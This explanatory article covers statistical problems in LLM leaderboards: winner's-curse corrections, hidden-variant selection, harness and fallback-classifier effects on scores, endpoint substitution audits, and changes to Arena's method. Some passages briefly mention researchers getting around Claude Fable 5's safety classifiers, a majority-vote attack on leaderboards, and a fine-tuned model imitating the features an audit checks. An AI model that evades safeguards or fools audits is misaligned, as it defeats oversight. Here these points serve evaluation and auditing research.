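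1. Draw m of the benchmark's N tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keep every model's result on each task drawn. Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9, which is 268 for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.
2. Rank all the models on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract the same model's score on the full benchmark.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences, and rescale the average to the full number of tasks.

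The estimate for first place is then

inflation = sqrt(m/N) × average of (winner's score on m tasks − its score on all N tasks)

The same calculation works for any other position. The square root is there because scores on fewer tasks are noisier. For SWE-bench Verified it is 0.73.

Using resamples smaller than the benchmark solves a problem with near-ties. Two equally good models will usually have slightly different published scores by luck. If each resample draws the full 500 tasks, that gap is about as large as the noise in the resample, so the lucky model gets an unfair advantage. Smaller resamples have enough noise to outweigh the gap. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, full-size resamples removed 68% of the winner's inflation and the smaller ones removed 85%.

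Very small resamples would also hide real gaps, so the estimate depends on the resample size, m. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, the estimated inflation is 1.1 points with an exponent of 0.9 and 1.9 points with an exponent of 0.4. Among exponents in that range, the default gave the smallest estimate on all 14 benchmarks that Xu and colleagues examined.

### What RULER finds

RULER lowers the scores of the two tied leaders on SWE-bench Verified from 79.2% to 78.3%. The 0.9-point adjustment is the average of the estimates for first and second place. In the resamples, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-place entry, which scored 78.8%, came first 26.4% of the time.

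RULER also gives each entry a range of positions that covers at least 80% of its resampled ranks. For both leaders, the range is first to sixth. Entries whose ranges all share at least one position form a tier, and the top tier has 13 of the 173 entries. Its size depends heavily on the method: it grows to 29 entries if the ranges cover 99% of the resampled ranks, and shrinks to four if results on tasks from the same software project are assumed to be correlated. Xu and colleagues treat the second calculation as a stress test because there are only 12 projects. The estimated inflation for first place barely changed in that test, from 1.12 to 1.16 points, so it is more dependable than the size of the tier.

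The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the increases were smaller than the 0.9 points of inflation estimated for the current leaders. Increases that small are weak evidence of progress by themselves, but they do not show that the seven records were false. The previous record was also a winning score and probably too high as well, and the inflation estimate comes from a single snapshot in February 2026. A task-by-task comparison of the old and new leaders would be a better test.

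The table shows the results for six of the 14 benchmarks. Tau2 tests models on simulated customer service.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted score | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| Tau2, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| Tau2, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
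| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 77.3 | 3 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

The largest adjustments are for the benchmarks with only 50 tasks. The telecom test also has few tasks, but its leader is well ahead, so luck had little effect on the result. Xu and colleagues calculate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce its inflation to half a point.

Leaderboards with thousands of test items can have stable leaders. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a resampling check on two leaderboards for search systems, one of which used 5,793 queries. In 1,000 resamples, the top entry on each leaderboard never fell below third place.

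### How well the adjustment works

To test RULER on real data, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks into two random halves. They ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other, which was not used to choose the winner. Over 200 splits of each benchmark, the winner's two scores differed by an average of 2.38 points. RULER, applied to the first half alone, reduced this difference to 0.73 points. Both figures are larger than they would be for a full benchmark, because each score uses only half the tasks.

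The adjustment worked better on some benchmarks than others. On SWE-bench Verified, it cut the error for first place from 1.96 points to 0.18, but the second-place score went from 0.66 points too high to 0.72 points too low. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, it cut the error from 7.8 points to 3.2. Adjusted scores are also still noisy. In the simulation with known true scores, the winner's average error fell from 1.41 points to 0.21, but its typical error in either direction (the root mean square) fell only from 1.97 to 1.55.

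RULER assumes that the tasks are independent draws from a larger population and that the set of models is fixed. The proof also assumes that the models fall into groups, with exactly equal ability within each group and clear gaps between groups. Real models don't fall into such neat groups, and the method can overcorrect when one model is well ahead. In the simulation with success rates of 50% and 60%, it subtracted 0.18 points from a winning score that needed almost no correction. RULER also treats each model's recorded answers as fixed, so it does not account for chance variation between runs.

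### Sets of plausible winners

RULER's top tier has no stated probability of containing the best model. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, gives a set of plausible winners with such a probability by adapting an established statistical procedure called Multiple Comparisons with the Best. Every model starts in the set, and the procedure removes one only if another model beats it by more than chance could explain. The procedure calculates the required margin by resampling the prompts and accounts for all the comparisons at once, so the margin is wider than it would be for a single pair. At the 95% level, the set should leave out the best model no more than 5% of the time.

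The researchers tried this on data calibrated to six tasks from the second edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's former ranking of open-weight models. The model in first place was truly the best 0% to 58% of the time. The sets of plausible winners met the 95% standard but contained 8 to 35 models.

These figures matter less to someone choosing a model than to someone claiming a record. If 20 models are within a tenth of a point of each other, the one in first place will rarely be the best, but a user who picks it loses at most a tenth of a point. A set of plausible winners shows which models could be the best, but not how much worse the others might be.

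The study found the same instability in a simulation of Arena. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* reports that removing 0.003% of the votes on the real site can be enough to change which model is in first place. The researchers searched for the votes whose removal would have the most effect, and removing the same number at random would rarely matter. Their result shows how few votes can separate the top two models, but it doesn't estimate how often chance reverses their order.

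A 95% guarantee of this kind normally covers a single calculation made after a preset number of tasks. But testers often check the standings while results are coming in and stop when the order looks clear. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked their rank intervals 200 times during each run. Intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at least once in 30 to 51% of runs.

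Their alternative remains valid however often the tester looks. For each pair of models, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets a fixed fraction λ of it that model A will outscore model B on the next task. When the tasks are independent draws from a large population, each result multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ × (A's score − B's score)

If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 times the starting amount is at most 5%. Reaching that amount is therefore good evidence that A is better. Khosravi and Huo combine the evidence from all pairs to rule out full rankings of the models, and report only what the remaining rankings have in common. The method requires a fixed list of models, so it suits a planned evaluation better than a public leaderboard that keeps adding entries.

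### How many hidden variants a lead can withstand

The methods so far deal with luck among the entries a leaderboard shows. A developer may also have tested other variants privately, and outsiders don't know how many there were or how similar their scores would have been. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead stopped being evidence that the developer has a better model than a particular rival.

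They divide the lead by its standard error to get z. If the developer tested only one model, a z above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level. If it tested k variants, all exactly as good as the rival, the probability that the best of them leads by at least z is

p = average over G of [1 − Φ((z − √r·G)/√(1 − r))^k]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, G is a standard normal variable for the luck all the variants share, and r is the correlation between their leads over the rival. For a given amount of shared luck, the term raised to the power k is the probability that every variant stays below z. Extra tries hardly help when r is close to 1, because the variants all score alike, but they help more as r falls and each variant becomes more of a separate chance to get lucky.

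The next table uses 27 variants, as in Meta's case, and assumes a correlation of 0.5 between each variant's score and the rival's.

| Correlation between variants' scores | z needed for significance | Equivalent number of independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 5 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| No assumption (Bonferroni correction) | 2.90 | 27 |

Nobody outside the company knows the correlation, so Yang and Chen draw a sensitivity curve that shows, for each assumed correlation, the largest number of hidden variants at which the lead is still significant. In the original edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the first-placed model led its rival with a z of 2.61. Allowing for errors in estimating the inputs, this lead is still significant with 8 variants if the correlation is at least 0.56, with 11 if it is at least 0.71, and with 30 if it is at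 least 0.86. For it to be significant with 27, every pair of variants would need a correlation of about 0.85 or more.

For comparison, Yang and Chen measured the lowest correlation within each of 12 families of related public models. The highest of these 12 values was 0.79. Models in a private family could be more alike than those in any of these families, so the comparison is inconclusive. The curve also doesn't show how many variants the developer tested.

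The assumed correlation has to be the lowest between any two variants, not the average. If a family has many near-copies and one very different variant, the average correlation is high, but the different variant still gives the developer a second real chance at a lucky score.

### Measuring the correlation on the ranked score

The correlation also has to be calculated for the score that determines the ranking. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on 14,042 MMLU questions and 1,319 GSM8K problems. The typical correlation between two variants was 0.90 when all the questions were pooled. But the Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models by their average accuracy across benchmarks, giving each benchmark equal weight. On that kind of average, the correlation between the same variants was only 0.46.

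The two figures differ because the smaller benchmark has the noisier score. GSM8K supplied fewer than 9% of the questions but about 91% of the random variation in the average, and the variants' results on it had a correlation of 0.40. MMLU, where the correlation was 0.94, contributed the other 9%. Weighting the two correlations by those shares gives about 0.45, close to the measured value.

Using the pooled figure would make leads look much safer than they are. With the same allowance for errors, the leader's z of 2.61 is large enough for 30 variants at a correlation of 0.86 but only 7 at 0.42. However, the lower figure assumes that a new edition of the test would have new questions on the same subjects. When Yang and Chen resampled MMLU's 57 subjects as whole blocks, to allow for a new edition that might cover different subjects, the correlation on the ranked score rose to 0.92. The right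 value therefore depends on which kind of new test the result should hold for.

Yang and Chen checked 394 claims from the Open LLM Leaderboard that one model was better than a neighbouring model from a different provider. Only three passed the ordinary test for a single comparison, and the median z was 0.17. The other 391 leads lacked statistical support even if the developer had tested no other variants in private.

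Neighbors in a sorted table are each other's closest rivals, so this result is weak evidence about models many places apart. Kotawala found only 11 of 40 pairs unresolved in the same edition of the leaderboard. Some leads near the top can also withstand a good deal of selection. In the second edition, the fourth-placed model's lead had a z of 3.01 and remained significant with 27 hidden variants under every adjustment in the main analysis.

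### What resampling leaves untouched

All these methods estimate how much a result would vary if the tester drew different tasks of the same kind. They cannot detect systematic errors. If a model has memorised the answers to half a benchmark, it will get those tasks right in the resamples too, and RULER will count the memorised answers as ability. Conversely, keeping a benchmark private does not reduce the winner's curse, which arises whenever somebody ranks models by noisy scores.

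A benchmark can also cover the wrong tasks for a particular user. Neuhof and Benjamini found in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that model rankings varied substantially between MMLU subjects. A model with a secure lead on the overall average may therefore not be the best for law or chemistry, and adding more questions in the same proportions would not change that.

Adaptive tuning is harder to account for. Yang and Chen's calculation covers a developer that chooses freely among variants it fixed in advance, but not one that uses each score to decide what to build next. Such a developer gradually learns the quirks of one particular set of questions, even if it never sees the answers.

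In an extreme case, a competitor can gain more by combining submissions than by picking the best one. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, and a competitor submits 500 sets of random guesses. The best set will score about 55%, a gain of 5 points over chance. The competitor can then take the 250 or so sets that scored above 50% and answer each question by majority vote among them. Each of those sets is slightly better than chance on these questions, and together they get about 65% right. On new questions, the same method would still score 50%.

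Blum and Hardt described an attack of this kind in *The Ladder* (2015), along with a defence for machine learning competitions. Their leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The team therefore can't detect small lucky improvements and build on them.

In practice, competitors seem to have gained much less from reusing tests than such attacks would allow. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) covers more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Participants could repeatedly test their models on one dataset, but a separate dataset, used only once, decided the final ranking. If they had adapted heavily to the first dataset, their scores should have fallen on the second, but Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One likely reason is that successive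 versions of a model make many of the same mistakes, so a hundred submissions give far fewer than a hundred independent chances of a lucky score.

The Kaggle results suggest that repeated testing does little harm when the answers are secret and the test is large. This is only partly reassuring about chat models, because many chat benchmarks have published answers, and some have as few as 50 tasks, so their scores contain much more noise that a developer can tune to. Developers can also train on material that resembles the test, as in the MuSR experiments, and a fresh set of similar questions would not reveal that they had done so.

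## Whether the model tested is the model people get

The statistical methods for handling luck apply to the system the tester ran, but a reader who picks a model from the leaderboard may get a different system under the same name. One name can cover several checkpoints, levels of reasoning effort, harnesses, hosting companies and safety filters, and a difference in any of these can change a score by more than the gap between neighbouring models.

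### One name, several systems

Arena deals with part of this problem by giving configurations separate rows. Arena's changelog has examples of most kinds:

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Claude Opus 5 at high and at maximum effort |
| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort, with and without the Codex harness |
| Host | The image model Seedream 4 on the hosting platform fal.ai and on ByteDance's official endpoint |
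| Checkpoint | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a version dated 17 October 2026 |
| Stage of release | Qwen3.7-Plus and an earlier preview, which Arena retired when it added the final version |
| Numerical precision | A Nemotron 3.5 model labelled NVFP4, a 4-bit number format |

What a leaderboard name refers to can also change. In March 2026 Arena added a date to the name of an older version of the image generator grok-imagine-image and gave the undated name to the latest version. Anyone who compared the February and March scores under that name would have been comparing two different models. In August Arena switched the scores of another image model, Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image, from fal.ai to the model's native endpoint without changing its name.

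Other differences do not appear in the leaderboard table. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's voting arena, where open-weight models at first ran without a system prompt while closed models typically came with default instructions. One open model, Chocolatine, needed a custom prompt to perform comparably. The operators also could not tell whether a closed model's answer came from the language model alone or whether its developer had added routing, tools or other processing.

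### The same model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. The nonprofit ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. These are some of the scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

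| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter, so the effect of one setting can depend on the others. ARC Prize argues that the harnesses serve different purposes. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

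Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scores 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over 7.8%.

Sol's low score was also partly due to the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can turn on, but ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark. He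 acknowledged that different settings for different developers could make comparisons unequal, but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and cost.

### Claude Fable 5 and its safety filters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went to a small group of trusted partners with some safeguards lifted. Separate AI systems called classifiers screened requests to Fable 5 for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Through the programming interface (API), which most evaluators used, customers got a refusal unless they had turned on this fallback.

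Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Benchmarks triggered the classifiers more often because many are full of science and security questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives a rate of about 8% for the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index and about 35% for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks.

Evaluators then had to decide how to score flagged tasks. If f is the share of tasks flagged, a is Fable 5's accuracy on the others, and b is Opus 4.8's accuracy on the flagged ones, the two simplest rules give

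score with fallback = (1 − f)·a + f·b

score with refusals as failures = (1 − f)·a

Vals AI published both. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second with 93.18% when fallback was allowed, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The difference, f·b, is 37.6 points, so Opus 4.8 supplied about two fifths of the correct answers credited to Fable 5. The classifiers must have flagged between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions, since Opus 4.8 answered 37.6% correctly and Fable 5 answered 55.56% correctly by itself. Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it was allowed to answer was therefore at least 89%. The drop to 94th place reflects how often the classifiers intervened, and is very little evidence of how much science the model knows.

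The overall Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, even though Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused almost all biology and cybersecurity questions. An average over mostly unaffected tasks can hide that a service is nearly unusable for one kind of work.

Each way of scoring suits a different reader:

| How the tester treats flagged tasks | Question the score answers |
|---|---|
| Counts the fallback model's answers | How well does the service work for someone with fallback turned on? |
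| Counts refusals as failures | How well does it work for an API customer without fallback? |
| Leaves them out | How capable is Fable 5 on requests the classifiers allow? |
| Removes the classifiers | How capable is the underlying model? |

Outside evaluators could not answer the last question, because Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 to the public. Leaving out flagged tasks also requires scoring the rival models on the same reduced set, since the classifiers don't remove tasks at random. Agents' Last Exam did this. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, it passed 22.8% and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. When tasks on which Opus 4.8 had helped were included, the figures were 22.0% and 24.0%. Anthropic's Claude Code harness recorded each switch of model in a log and not in the answer, so a tester who read only the answers would have credited all of them to Fable 5.

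ARC Prize declined to test Fable 5 because Anthropic required every customer to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, and ARC Prize sends its semi-private tasks only to companies that agree to keep no data. As Willison noted, Fable 5 still had no published ARC-AGI-3 result when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, but the missing result was not evidence that Fable 5 was weak.

### The same name after a suspension

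On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked a method Amazon researchers had used to get around the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic described no change to the underlying model, but a programmer could have got different results from Fable 5 in June and July.

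On 12 July Arena recalculated Fable 5's scores on its code, vision, document and search leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. It gave no reason, but the most likely one is the change of safeguards. Arena did not mention the text or agent leaderboards in its changelog entry. It had added the model to those on 10 June, so their scores may have continued to combine votes from before and after 1 July.

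Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, still fell back to Claude Opus 5 or Opus 4.8. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model scored 22.90% on SRE Bench with fallback and 10.69% when fallback-assisted tasks were counted as failures. Other models had helped on 195 of the 262 tasks. The percentages imply that Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%), and that 32 of the 195 assisted tasks succeeded (16%). The unassisted tasks may have been easier, so 42% is not an estimate of what the model would have scored without filters.

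### OpenAI's o3 before and after release

A preview can also differ from the model that is eventually released. Arena said in 2025 that Meta should have labelled its experimental Llama 4 more clearly, but even a clearly labelled preview can leave a lasting impression of a model that people can't get.

In December 2024 OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The preview scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private tasks with 6 samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples and about 172 times the computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) puts the cost per task at roughly $26 for the first run and $4,560 for the second, using later prices. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model on 75% of the benchmark's public training set.

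OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was a different model from the one tested earlier. The released version scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks, and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept that result off its leaderboard because it covered too few tasks. It warned that the figure probably overstated the model's ability, since answers that came back sooner were more often correct.

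ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists several differences between the o3 preview tested in December and the released o3, besides their being different models. The released version could process images, had less computing power available for each answer, had been tuned for chat and other products, and had not been trained directly on ARC-AGI. Nobody has measured how much each difference contributed to the released model's lower score. More computing power raised the preview's score by 12 points, but even with less, the preview scored 23 points higher than the released model at medium effort. The December scores were valid for the preview, and ARC Prize added a notice to the original announcement when o3 came out.

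### Why downloading the weights is not enough

The files distributed under an open-weight model's name can also change, although anyone can keep a copy that the developer cannot alter. The repository that holds the weights also contains a chat template, which converts a conversation into the exact text the model reads, including the markers between turns. A developer can correct the template or another file without renaming the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an account of debugging Kimi K2's use of tools in the serving software vLLM, identifies a specific repository revision with the updates for each of two versions of the model. Two testers who both downloaded Kimi K2 could therefore have different files.

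Most people use large open models through a hosting company, which makes further choices about how to run them. It may quantise the weights (store them with fewer bits) to save memory and money. The operators of compar:IA warn that some hosts do this without telling users. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts also differed in the variants they offered, the length of text they accepted and their speed. A model that needs a long document to answer a question will fail on a host that cuts the document short.

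### Comparing an endpoint with reference weights

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for such differences. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the weights, collects several answers from each, and calculates

distance = similarity within the reference answers + similarity within the endpoint's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

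Each term is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt, and similarity is the number of positions at which two answers match. If both groups come from the same model, answers should be as similar across groups as within them, so the distance should be close to zero. To find out how large the distance can be by chance, the auditor repeatedly draws both groups from the reference copy.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected quantised or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77%. Gao and colleagues then used it on 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. They accepted either full or 16-bit precision as faithful to Meta's weights. Eleven endpoints failed:

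| Host | Endpoints that failed |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 3 |
| Groq | 2 |
| Fireworks | 1 |
| Replicate | 1 |
| Anyscale, Azure, Deepinfra, Together | 0 |

Liang co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses the connection and states that the company did not know about the research before publication.

Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But a failed test does not mean that the answers were worse. Differences in output explained only about 39% of the variation in the gaps between endpoints' scores on HumanEval, the coding test. A host can also fail without altering the weights, by ignoring the requested temperature or adding a system prompt.

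### Later tests and honest hosts

A method by Zhu and colleagues, summarised in *DiFR* (2025), needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. The auditor ranks that answer among about 100 from a local copy of the model, by the probability the local model assigns to each. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so an excess of high or low ranks suggests that they differ. *DiFR* compares outputs generated with a shared random seed, which leaves far less room for legitimate variation but requires the endpoint to use that seed.

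Recent work has focused on false positives, in which a test reports a substituted model when there was none. *AgentProv* (2026) found that hosts' system prompts could cause this error in text-based tests. Its own test instead compares which tools a model calls, because small changes to a prompt rarely affect which ones it calls. The test detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of checkpoints tested.

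*API-TAIL* (2026) still uses text, but allows for hosts' settings. For each answer, it measures how surprising the words are to a local copy of the claimed model:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A different temperature or an added system prompt tends to shift the scores of all answers together. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero, then counts the answers with a z-score above 3. The endpoint fails if it produces more of these answers than genuine copies of the model do under 16 to 19 plausible configurations.

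The researchers tested 26 ordinary endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. With 200 requests per audit, none triggered a false alarm more than 6.9% of the time. They then mixed in answers from other models to simulate a host that secretly sends 10% of requests to a substitute. The audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The methods of Gao and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues never detected it in the main short-answer comparisons, after the researchers adjusted them to tolerate the same range of honest settings. But Gao and colleagues designed their test for endpoints that alter every answer, which are easier to detect.

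Passing the new audit does not prove that a host serves the model it claims to, either. The audit never detected the substitution when 10% of answers came from Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, running on the developer's own platform with default settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also cites an experiment in which a weaker model, fine-tuned for the purpose, imitated the features that an audit looked for.

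*API-TAIL* found earlier that a developer's own endpoint applied a presence penalty of about 1.5, which discourages a model from reusing words. Even the official service may therefore differ from the downloaded weights run at default settings, and an auditor has to decide which to use as the reference.

Moonshot uses its own service as the reference for checking other companies that host Kimi. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes Moonshot's first tool, which replays a fixed set of conversations on another company's endpoint and checks whether the tool calls and the reasons replies ended match those from the official service. Moonshot released a broader tool with Kimi K2.6, and Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* gives reference scores for it, such as 98.4% on the 2025 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts at temperature 1.0 with up to 98,304 tokens per answer. These checks find faults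 that matter to users, but a host could match the scores while serving slightly different weights. Although Moonshot competes with the hosts it checks, they can verify its results because the tools are public.

### What identifies a tested system

To match a score to a service, a reader needs these details:

- the developer's full name for the model, with its date or repository revision, and whether it was a preview
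- the host, the endpoint and the numerical precision
- the system prompt and, for open weights, the chat template
- the reasoning effort, temperature, other sampling settings and output limit
- the harness and its version, the tools allowed, and how it handles long conversations
- the treatment of refusals, time-outs and answers from a fallback model
- the dates of the test

Services such as OpenRouter pass requests to many hosts, so the name of the service does not identify the endpoint. *KBF* (2026) therefore used one chosen host for each reference model and turned off automatic switching to others.

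Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic hosted the model for the test, which used maximum effort, a temperature of 1, a limit of 128,000 output tokens and Opus 4.8 as the fallback. It does not give the version of the classifiers, which Anthropic can adjust at any time. The test date, 9 June, does at least show that the score applies to the service as it was before the suspension.

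## How the date of a leaderboard snapshot changes the ranking

Two people can look up the same checkpoint on the same leaderboard and find different ranks because they looked on different days. Four things may have changed in between:

- the models listed, since an addition or removal can move the others down or up
- the votes or tasks behind the scores
- the scoring method
- the age of the benchmark relative to the models' training data

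The date of a snapshot matters even when the questions and scoring stay the same, because only models trained after a benchmark's release can have learned from the published test. SWE-bench Verified dates from 2024, so a 2026 model's lead over a 2023 model reflects real progress and possibly also exposure to the test.

Readers often compare a new model's current score with an old model's score from its launch announcement. If A is the old model and B the new one, the difference splits into two parts:

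B now − A then = (B now − A now) + (A now − A then)

Subtracting model A's launch score from model B's current score gives the gap between the models on the current snapshot plus the drift in A's score since launch, which has nothing to do with B. Suppose A had 1,400 points at launch and has 1,420 today, while B has 1,450. The difference is 50 points, of which 30 are B's lead and 20 are drift.

### Changes to Arena's method

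Arena has logged its changes of method publicly since July 2025. These are the main ones that affect its text leaderboard:

| Date | Change | Effect on a comparison with older scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Limits how often the most repeated prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes | Models that did well on those prompts may lose points |
| 23 July 2025 | Gives more weight to rarer battles | Intervals are wider, so more models tie |
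| 17 September 2025 | Removes votes from users with anomalous voting patterns | Gaps between models may widen |
| 16 October 2025 | Narrows the coding category, including for past votes | Old and new coding ranks use different prompts |
| 13 January 2026 | Applies vote filters more consistently | Ranks change little overall, but scores based on few votes may move more |
| 12 May 2026 | Counts votes from direct chats | The mix of prompts changes, and past scores shift slightly |

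The September filter targets people who vote arbitrarily. Such votes pull every win rate towards 50%. If a tenth of votes were random, a true win rate of 70% would appear as 68%, and the stronger model's lead would shrink from 147 points to 131. Removing those votes would restore the 16 points without any change in either model.

In October 2025, Arena narrowed its coding category by removing prompts that looked like code but had nothing to do with programming, such as text formatted in markdown. It applied the new rule to past votes too, so coding scores within a later snapshot are comparable with each other, but a coding rank from September is not directly comparable with one from November.

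The votes added in May 2026 came from an experiment, begun in March, in which Arena turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. These prompts tend to be longer and harder, and more of them concern coding or following instructions. The two corrections introduced at the same time, for the position of the answer and for the company behind the earlier turns, do not adjust for this change in prompts. A model that is good at coding could therefore gain points without improving. Arena also left out battles that users skipped, so the added votes include no ties. Since a tie counts as half a win for each side, adding these votes will tend to spread the scores apart. Arena planned to add the votes from March to May gradually over the following month, so even two snapshots from after 12 May may include different numbers of them.

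Arena's leaderboard for agents has had larger changes. Until 30 September 2026, its steerability score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that needed no correction earned no credit. The new score counts every turn that Arena can judge. On 12 October, Arena replaced a measure of how quickly models recovered from command-line errors with one of how often they made them, and reported that many models had shifted. A model could therefore have risen on either measure between September and October without changing.

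### Style control becomes the default

The largest documented change in Arena's text rankings came from a correction for the style of answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, introduced it in August 2024 as an option. The method adds four style terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = (A's score − B's score)/174 + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

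Each z describes how the two answers differ in length or in the number of headers, bold phrases or lists. It is the difference divided by the sum, (A − B)/(A + B), rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by the sum makes a gap of 20 tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The fit estimates the coefficients γ and the scores together from the votes. Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249. An answer that was longer than the other by one standard deviation on this scale had an advantage of about 43 Arena points.

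Style control left the leader in place but moved some well-known models a long way:

| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Several models share a rank because Arena treated scores with overlapping confidence intervals as ties. LMArena later began to report a raw rank beside each score, so sixth place in 2024 may not mean the same as sixth place in a later table.

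*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control has been the default view on LMArena since May 2025. A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face from around April 2025 gives Grok-3-Preview-02-24 two ranks, 2 and 5, apparently without and with style control. Anyone who read only the default column before and after the switch could have concluded that Grok had fallen behind other models. LMArena also relaunched its site in May and kept the old one running, so the mix of visitors and prompts may have changed too. In August 2025 LMArena returned its search leaderboard to scores without style control, because style affected votes differently there.

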